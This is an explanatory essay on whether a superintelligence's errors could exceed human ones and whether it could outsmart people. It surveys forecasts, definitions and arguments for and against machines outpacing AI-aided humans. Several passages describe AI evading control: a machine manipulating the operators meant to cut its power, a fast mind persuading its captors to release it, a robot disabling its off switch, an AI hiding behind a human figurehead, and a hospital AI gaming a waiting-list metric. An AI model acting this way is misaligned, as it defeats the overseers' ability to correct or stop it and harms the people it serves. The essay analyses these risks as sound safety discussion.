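# Could a superintelligence's mistakes do more harm than human ones, and could it outsmart us?

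## What the question means and where it came from

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, in nearly every kind of thinking. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about what would happen if somebody built one. They have repeatedly asked whether its mistakes would do more harm than human ones, and whether it could outsmart people, meaning get its way against their wishes through better prediction, planning, persuasion or technical skill.

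These are separate questions, because a machine could outsmart people without making a mistake. Suppose people plan to control a clever machine by standing ready to cut its power. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1970, in a passage reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), that the machine could recommend its own operators. It could recommend good pay for them, choose older men with little fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. People would then have lost control of the machine.

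*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. The error is harmful, but the agent has no opponent to outsmart.

Whether a machine outsmarts people also depends on how capable the people are. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an online essay, describes hypothetical AIs that are only moderately superhuman and can do nothing spectacular, yet defeat humanity because people respond incompetently. On the other hand, aided people, meaning people who use AI tools but make the final decisions themselves, may be far harder to beat than Good's ageing operators.

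Both questions depend largely on planning. A planner, such as a general or a company deciding where to build a factory, is a person, group or AI that chooses a course of action that lasts months or years and whose value becomes clear only later. Planners may not find out whether a plan was good until they have spent the money, whereas a chess player finds out whether an idea was good within hours.

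### What counts as superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's chapter summary, describes the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's case for taking this seriously starts with hardware, since electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had already considered a smaller gap in 1993, in another passage that Muehlhauser reprints. He imagined a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Vinge argued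 that over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to their release.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. It does best on work that splits into parts. People disagree about how much more a group achieves as it grows. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader objected that significant advances per scientist had fallen a thousandfold or more between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. If they are right, the fall is weak evidence of how well large groups think.

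A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, a forum encyclopaedia entry by Pablo and Leo, adds that such a system must be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

Bostrom thought that any of the three could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, found that conclusion odd, and the doubt is reasonable for speed in particular. A mind that thinks a million times faster gets through many more ideas, but it is disputed whether any of them would be beyond a human-quality mind.

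*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, defines superintelligence more concretely than "much smarter than the best human brains". The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years. It should also finish in a tenth of the time or less. It must do this on virtually all tasks, which rules out AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's programs for playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins.

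The experts in this comparison get only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could spend the ten years building a superintelligence and then hand it the problem.

The restriction makes it harder to judge whether a superintelligence could outsmart people, because its real opponents would have AI of their own. Genewein and colleagues consider a definition on which a system counts only if it performs about as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They note that this bar could be much higher if AI keeps amplifying what people can do, and they stay with the lower one. A machine could therefore far exceed the 2010 bar, and we still wouldn't know whether it could outsmart people aided by AI.

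In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI. The DeepMind bar partly answers this complaint by fixing the size of the human team, its tools and its deadline, although nobody could actually run the test.

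### A mistake, a wrong aim and misuse

Suppose a hospital tells an AI to cut its waiting list for surgery. Six months later the list is much shorter, but several hundred people who needed operations have not had them.

Perhaps the AI made a mistake. It was trying to get everyone treated sooner, but when it merged two sets of records, it read a code for "assessed" as "operated on" and removed those patients from the list. A mistake in this sense is an outcome the system itself was trying to avoid, caused by a false belief, a bad plan or a failed action.

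Perhaps instead the AI had a wrong aim, meaning a goal that differed from what people wanted. Its training rewarded it for keeping the list short. Hospital rules let it remove anyone who missed two phone calls, so it rang patients when they were unlikely to answer. The AI believed nothing false, and its plan to shorten the list worked.

Or perhaps a manager with a bonus at stake told the AI to delete the patients least likely to complain and to disguise the gaps. That is misuse, because the AI followed its instructions and the bad intent was the manager's.

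The patients are equally badly off in all three stories, so we can't tell from the harm alone what caused it. It helps more to ask what the AI would have done if it had seen the outcome in advance. It would have changed course if the cause was a mistake, but not if the cause was a wrong aim. This difference matters a great deal once systems become more capable. Greater ability tends to prevent mistakes such as misreading codes, but it doesn't correct a wrong aim and may help the AI pursue one more effectively, since a more capable AI should also be better at working out when patients will miss the phone.

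Shah and colleagues divide the risks in nearly the same way. They call it misalignment when an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake when the AI did not know it was causing harm. They interpret "knowingly" very broadly, so an AI counts as misaligned even if its training has convinced it that a harmful action is good. They also list structural risks, in which no single agent is at fault, as when several hospitals' systems each push difficult patients towards the others. They warn that real cases mix these sources. For instance, a wrong aim usually begins as somebody's mistake, as when the hospital rewarded a number instead of treatment.

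Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They argue that testing and other ordinary safety engineering practices work well when there is no adversary, and that such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. But their paper covers AI on a par with the top one per cent of skilled adults, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. It is unclear whether the argument also applies to a system whose plans people cannot check.

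A remedy for one risk can also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for giving AI the right aims plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. In the hospital example, an AI that reliably does what its users want would be more useful to a dishonest manager as well as an honest one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the conflict is avoidable in principle, but they look to measures such as good governance to contain it.

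### From Turing to Bostrom

The worry predates the computer. Muehlhauser's timeline begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and recommended destroying them all.

Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science in the 1930s, gave his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage. Turing was claiming that machines would outsmart us, or at least overtake us. He didn't mention machine errors in the quoted lines.

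Nine years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave a reason to be alarmed by machines even if they were no cleverer than people. He thought draughts programs had already refuted the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that somebody did not put in, because after ten to twenty hours of play and training they could beat the person who had programmed them. His larger point was that a machine may work so fast that it finishes its task long before its makers understand what it is doing, and their criticism then comes too late to be useful.

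In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine learns strategy from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival. In both examples, the harm comes from the aim people gave the machine rather than from a mistake of its own. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they had better check beforehand that they have given it the purpose they truly want and not "a colorful imitation of it". He also thought that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better than machines, though that level might keep rising.

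Good supplied the mechanism that still dominates the debate. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, which he expected to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The key passage appears in full in Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Its argument is short:

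1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Even if a machine could design a better one, the improvements might not keep coming quickly, since each might be harder to find than the one before. According to Genewein and colleagues, progress accelerates if AI speeds up AI research by more than the research gets harder, and slows if it doesn't. They add that explosive growth normally levels off in finite systems. Nobody knows where it would level off for AI.

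Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain to people how to control it. Later writers often leave out that condition. Good himself grew less hopeful about control. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should now read "extinction", because he thought international competition would prevent anyone from holding the machines back.

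Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) drew these strands together and gave the debate its most familiar image, that our fate might come to depend on a machine's decisions as the fate of gorillas now depends on ours. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, judged it much more rigorous and comprehensive than anything before it. The debate had mostly been about a superintelligence's aims and how to control it when an essay devoted to honest error, *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, appeared in January 2025. Its author accepts that a superintelligence could kill everyone if it wanted to, but fears that it will do so by accident even if it doesn't want to.

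### AI in December 2026

AI has now done some things that no person had managed. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and faster methods for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that much of computing depends on. AI has also moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Such work is expensive, but a cautious estimate in the same report is that the computing cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a billion-dollar job would cost about a quarter of a million dollars six years later. AI still lacks breadth, however. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects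 but "not yet general enough" to match an ordinary person across most mental work, let alone a research field across all of it. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written during the public alarm of September 2026. He says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence at all.

People who take the prospect seriously tend to hold one or more of four positions. Some argue that human intelligence is no guarantee against being outsmarted, because no law of nature keeps people the best planners on Earth. Others expect people to keep pace by using much of the same technology themselves. Some think a superintelligence's mistakes would do more harm than human ones, because it would act on a larger scale and people might not recognise an error until the damage was done. Others think a more capable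 system would do less harm than people do, because people cause so much harm through ignorance or unclear thinking.

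## The case that human intelligence guarantees nothing

People who hold this position usually start from a comparison with other apes, as Bostrom did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in Scientific American, in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, the now endangered animals would probably wish they hadn't. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he named this the gorilla problem. It asks "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Step by step, the argument runs:

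1. People dominate other animals through intelligence and not through strength.
2. The human brain is nowhere near the greatest intelligence that is physically possible.
3. People can build machines that pass it.
4. When one party is far abler than another, the less able party depends on the abler one's goodwill.
5. So if people build such machines, they will depend on the machines' goodwill.

Goodwill here requires only that the more capable party's aims allow for what the weaker party wants, whether or not it feels anything. Human intelligence would no longer be what prevents the machines from harming people, though it doesn't follow that they will.

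Writers who accept all five steps still reach very different conclusions. Russell thought in 2016 that making such machines safe was feasible but not easy. A robot with the fixed aim of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Russell would instead build a robot that is unsure what people want. If somebody reaches for the switch, that robot has evidence that it was about to do something wrong, and so has a reason not to disable the switch.

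Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, are much gloomier. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book's central claim is that people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default. MIRI goes further in *The Problem* (2024), where it expects human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Russell agrees with them that people would need the goodwill but disagrees about whether anyone can supply it, which is a question about aims.

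Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees, he writes, survive "only because we deign to allow it". The argument that a superintelligence could outsmart us requires it to have an advantage only in the abilities that decide conflicts, which seldom include recalling digits.

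A review in Reason, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, makes a better objection, which concerns the claim about goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. The reviewer complains that this definition assumes their conclusion, because understanding and acting are separate capacities. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts journey times but can't clear the traffic. Steering also takes feedback, memory, lasting goals and some means of acting.

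The complaint about the definition is fair, because the less able party depends on the abler one's goodwill only if the abler one has goals and can act on them. But that is little reassurance if people build such machines, and they have commercial reasons to. For example, an AI that spends nearly two weeks translating a large program from one programming language to another needs some form of everything on the reviewer's list.

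### The limits of the human brain

Bostrom argues, partly from evolution, that the human brain is far from the maximum possible intelligence. In *Superintelligence* he suggests that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Our ancestors' abilities grew slowly, and they started a civilisation soon, by evolutionary standards, after they became capable of it. It would be a strange coincidence if the minimum intelligence needed to start one were also close to the maximum possible.

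The brain's physical limits are easier to quantify. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal takes about a millisecond to cross the brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that working memory, the store people use while they think something through, holds about four items. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people produce about ten bits of information a second in deliberate activities such as typing, talking or playing a video game, while their senses take in around a billion bits a second.

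The skull also limits the size of the human brain. An adult brain fills about 1.3 litres, roughly three times as much as a chimpanzee's. MIRI points out that the birth canal could widen only so far before it interfered with walking upright, which restricted how large a brain evolution could produce. By contrast, engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

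None of these figures measures intelligence. A transistor does far less than a neuron, and the brain runs some 86 billion neurons at once on about 20 watts, far more efficiently than computers do. Limited communication may even have helped people. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people formed deep models of the world, and of one another, because they could communicate so little of what they knew. A machine without that limit might never learn to do the same. Still, the limits on the brain's speed, memory and size come from its materials and from childbirth, and neither constrains engineers building a machine.

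Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are among Genewein's co-authors, have given the idea of a maximum an exact form. Their measure of intelligence adds up how well an agent π does on every task μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V is the agent's expected reward on a task. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. A hypothetical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. It treats every computable account of the world as a hypothesis, updates on what it observes and plans with the result. No computer can carry out these calculations in full, so AIXI's score doesn't show how high a physical machine could score.

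Go is the clearest case of machines passing people without a pause. MIRI recalls that programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest in about a year. AlphaGo Zero, a later DeepMind program, started with no knowledge of human games and was better than any human player within three days. Go has fixed rules and quick results, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. Planners rarely have those advantages, but the human level in Go was evidently not a natural stopping point.

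### Six advantages of digital minds

People know an AI's complete code, so they can run it on different machines, speed it up, pause it and copy it. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that follow from this, all of which grow with computing power.

1. Input and output are faster. Current models can take in several books in seconds, while a person needs six or seven hours for one longish novel.
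2. Thinking is faster, and can follow more lines of thought at once. Suppose a company receives a hostile takeover bid on Friday evening. By Monday morning, an AI running at ten times human speed has had the equivalent of nearly four weeks to consider it.
3. Working memory is larger. A lawyer who redrafts one clause of a tax law has to go and look up the clauses it affects. An AI could keep the whole law in view while it writes.
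4. The hardware is replaceable. If a flood threatens a data centre, the operators can move the AI to another one, perhaps with better chips, and it carries on from where it was.
5. Copies are exact and include everything the original has learned. A hospital that spends fifteen years training a surgeon has one surgeon. A firm that has trained an AI to audit accounts can have a thousand the next morning, and pause most of them when the busy season ends.
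6. Copies can share experience directly. If one delivery robot slips on an icy bridge, the rest can have its recordings by the evening, and even the adjustments that the fall produced in its network. Genewein and colleagues caution that a recording of somebody else's actions doesn't always contain enough to learn how to act.

People benefit from faster computers as well, though Genewein and colleagues expect AIs to benefit disproportionately.

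The advantages of speed and copying multiply. If a company ran 10,000 copies of an AI exactly as good as a human expert, each at ten times human speed, they would do 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 expert-years of work in a year. The same work would take 10,000 people ten years. The company would be close to the minimum DeepMind sets for superintelligence, even though no single copy would be smarter than a human expert.

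This assumes that the work can be divided among copies. Suppose the project includes a chain of steps, each needing the result of the one before, that would take one expert 30 years. A system working ten times as fast would take three years, and extra copies wouldn't shorten that. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how clever the people or machines running it are.

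It also assumes that the copies don't repeat one another's work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) accounts for duplication with a term from economics: the output of L researchers working at the same time grows as L^λ, with λ no greater than 1. If λ is 1, there is no duplication and the year's total remains 100,000 expert-years. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 copies achieve only as much as 100 that never overlap, and the total falls to 1,000. I didn't take either value of λ from data.

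Both are illustrations, since λ for copies of an AI is unknown. The work of copies of one model may overlap more than people's work does, because the copies start with the same ideas and blind spots, or less, because they can exchange notes quickly. Human teams also lose work to overlap. If the loss is equally bad on both sides, the copies keep a tenfold lead over 10,000 people through speed alone.

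### Did culture put people in charge?

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people dominate through cooperation and through know-how that communities build up over many generations, rather than through individual intelligence.

Henrich's best evidence is explorers who starved where other people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships into the Canadian Arctic, and ice trapped them near King William Island. All 129 men died, in a region where the Netsilik Inuit hunted seals and raised families. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha made cakes from a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate nardoo too, but they skipped preparation steps that make it safe, and they wasted away even though they ate their fill. Henrich also cites experiments in which toddlers did about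 as well as chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from others.

Franklin's crew were presumably as clever as the people whose land they were crossing, so Henrich has a strong case that raw intelligence is not enough. But if people dominate because they accumulate and share knowledge better than any other animal, that advantage is no more guaranteed to last than an advantage in intelligence, since machines might come to do both better. Machines also start from a better position than Franklin's crew, because current models have already absorbed much of what people have written down. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the cultural evolution of superintelligent AIs would eventually be much faster than ours. People have to compress what they know into speech or writing, which somebody else then has to unpack.

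Henrich's cases do count against the idea that a lone genius could work everything out in a sealed room. Nobody deduces how to prepare nardoo from first principles; people have to try things and see who gets ill, which can't be rushed. In a related thought experiment, Genewein and colleagues consider a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They find it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity.

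### Are human minds already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch objects to the idea that a machine could be to people what people are to gorillas. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he starts from the fact that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program too. Deutsch holds that people are also universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. A machine might be faster than people or remember more, but on this view it couldn't have a different kind of mind.

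If Deutsch is right, the gorilla comparison fails in one respect, because people could understand a superintelligence's plan given enough time, while a gorilla could never understand a plan to cut down its forest.

Even if humans could in principle work out anything a superintelligence can, they may not have enough time. Suppose a model carries out a trillion arithmetical operations for each word it writes. A person who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years to work out the first word. Being able to do the calculation in principle wouldn't help that person compete with the model. Scale matters too. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person. They think it hard to deny that this would be superintelligence, even though each AI would have an ordinary mind.

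Even if human intelligence is universal, that offers little comfort. Deutsch answers that people can use computers to add to their speed and memory, so the outcome depends on how well people do with that help.

### What could stop machines near the human level

People would stay ahead without effort only if some obstacle stopped machines below the human level or just above it. Hardware is the obvious candidate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips have provided about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment has grown about 2.5-fold, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient. Together, these gains have increased effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software, about elevenfold a year. Investors can't raise their spending at that rate forever, and energy or chip supplies could run short sooner. Larger systems also spend more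 of their time moving data between chips. But there is no particular reason for money or electricity to run out just as machines reach the human level.

Current AI algorithms may prove inadequate. Developers train a large network to predict text and then refine it, partly by rewarding success on tasks. The resulting models still have trouble learning continuously as they work and judging how uncertain they are. So far researchers have eased such problems by adding to the method. It is unclear whether they can keep doing so or will need something quite different.

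Data is the obstacle most closely tied to the human level, because the best data comes from humans. High-quality text may run out later this decade, and models that train naively on their own output can get worse. One way around this is for a model to use extra computing power to improve its answers, so that the next model can train on the improved versions. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess in a similar way. But chess has a clear winner, and general work is much harder to grade when it is better than any grader could do.

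A related worry is that models trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. If it exists, it could keep each AI at about the human level, and AI's rapid gains on tests would mostly reflect mastery of what people already know how to define and check. Large groups of copies might still surpass human organisations, for the reasons illustrated by the example of the 10,000 experts.

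Finally, research gets harder as people make the easier discoveries. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it could support 18 times as many artificial researchers in a little over a year, though this accounts only for their thinking and not for the experiments they would need to run.

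Ord sets out the race between these two effects. Let A be how efficiently AI systems use computing power when they do research, and hold the computing power itself fixed. Then A grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Here k is a constant, λ is the allowance for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller. With λ at 0.7, for example, r is 1.3 when β is 0.4, so doublings speed up, but r is 0.7 when β is 1, so they slow down.

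Ord points out that such equations leave out the time each round of improvement takes, which limits how fast growth can be. Researchers, human or artificial, have to build and test one system before it can help with the next. Growth can accelerate towards infinity only if the rounds keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. The fastest phase would probably end once the rounds could shrink no further. This limit affects how suddenly machines might pass people more than whether they do.

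Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least for groups of AIs. They don't think superintelligence would be all-powerful, because it would still have to wait for physical experiments, work from incomplete measurements and obey the speed of light. But these limits lie well above anything people can do, so they don't prevent AI from surpassing us.

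### Forecasts in November 2026

The evidence that changed forecasts most in late 2026 was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic develops the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

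Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Five days later the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather keep its automated researchers and lose all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest,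 gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The second milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task. The forecasters put the chance of that before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

A system that beat individual experts at everything would still fall short of DeepMind's standard, which requires beating whole research fields. But a company could easily run thousands of copies of such a system, so the gap might not last long.

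The forecasters used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their own detailed model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of the current acceleration, and a later date when the runs also had to match a slower pace in May. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on information about the same company. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration this large by November. The forecasters looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion.

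Their record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Their forecast dates also move a lot. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

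The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz also takes the evidence seriously but is more cautious about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he thinks the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed development and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

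## The case that people with AI tools can keep pace

Even if a company builds a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the people that AI might try to outsmart will have AI tools of their own. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that the contest that matters is therefore between people aided by AI and an AI that makes its own long-term plans. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking, marketing and parts of science. But chess champions play without help only because the rules forbid it, and no such rule stops a company from using AI to defend its computers. When Barak and Edelman reposted the essay on a forum, they said it was closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's.

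### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, even though the bridge must stand for a century, because others can test the design before anyone builds it. Planning how to make a company as valuable as possible in ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the plan with confidence until the company has followed it. AI with only short-term goals could still do a great deal, such as driving cars and trading shares.

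People would lose control of AI, on this account, only if two hypotheses were both true:

1. Some powerful AI will have long-term goals.
2. In several key fields, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

Barak and Edelman grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI could have ambitions of its own, but they dispute that it could outmatch people with AI tools. Suppose such an AI wants to break into a bank. The bank's defenders use tools whose only aim is to find and repair flaws in code. If these tools find flaws as well as the intruder does, planning years ahead gives the intruder no technical advantage. The bank is in trouble only if ambitious AIs are much better at finding and repairing flaws, because it must then either accept the weaker tools or rely on an AI with plans of its own.

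Barak and Edelman give two reasons to think people can avoid the weaker position. First, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Scientists took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, which undergraduates now learn. So a person with a simple checking tool might follow reasoning that neither could have produced. Second, engineers might extract useful short-term parts from an AI with long-term goals, though Edelman conceded in the discussion that this would probably be extremely hard.

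The argument depends on a clearer distinction between short-term and long-term goals than exists in practice. One reader pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof. Good software engineers also plan years ahead when they choose how to structure a program. If the best engineering and science need long-term planning, an AI that lacks it will be a weaker tool.

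### An AI chief executive

In Barak and Edelman's main thought experiment, a company led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers competes against one run entirely by AI.

The human chief executive's advisers can simulate the effects of different decisions and recommend one, but they have to explain how it would improve something people can measure. They might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive can understand and weigh that suggestion, and check a year later whether market share went up.

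An AI chief executive may choose a strategy that has no short explanation. When a chess program sacrifices its queen, the only full justification is sometimes an enormous tree of moves with a good answer to every reply. A company that adopted such a strategy would have to follow it blindly for years, since the benefit might come only at the end. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to this. They also doubt that such strategies work outside games, because accidents would upset any plan that depends on a long series of moves and countermoves. They expect an AI engineer to dominate a human engineer without AI tools, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one.

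Chess only partly supports this case, because it suggests that people with AI tools can keep pace for years and then stop doing so. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner would now contribute nothing. Business is far messier than chess, so people may contribute for longer there.

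A critic at the time asked what the human chief executive would do. The head of Amazon might read about 1,000 pages of reports in a day, all summaries prepared by other people. An AI could take in the company's records directly, down to how individual customers use the website. If that extra information leads to better decisions, the AI has an advantage. If the human's advisers digest it so well that the human only has to approve their recommendations, the human-led company might keep pace commercially, but the advisers would be running it.

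Barak answered that chief executives today are seldom the cleverest people in their companies, and that their engineers don't end up in charge just by being cleverer. He also thought people choose leaders partly by whose side they seem to be on, so an AI would face suspicion and might have to be twice as good as a human rival to get the same job. The critics replied that an AI could hide behind a human front, and that plenty of people would volunteer for that role if it made them rich.

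### Does intelligence matter less for longer plans?

Barak and Edelman's case against the AI chief executive depends on diminishing returns to skill as forecasts and plans reach further into the future. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule at predicting tomorrow's weather, but its lead shrinks for later dates, and eventually it does no better than the seasonal average. As AI Impacts, a research group, summarises the argument, short-term goals reward detailed prediction, but the best anyone can do for long-term goals is follow rules of thumb, which take only moderate skill.

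Long-term strategy may have little headroom, meaning that the best human performance is already close to the best possible. If so, even a vastly more intelligent planner can't do much better.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite data from Dal Bó and colleagues, who matched Swedish army recruits' test results to the men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
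|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Chief executives of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They think companies that pay their chief executives so much are unlikely to be choosing the wrong people.

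The scores fit another explanation equally well. A chief executive also needs charm, stamina, experience and luck, and the cleverest people are not especially likely to have all of these. Suppose companies choose people three standard deviations above average in overall suitability, and suitability has a correlation of 0.28 with the test score, where 1 is a perfect match. The average chief executive would then score 3 × 0.28 = 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, almost exactly the Swedish figure. These inputs are only illustrative, but in this example a higher score helps even the cleverest candidates.

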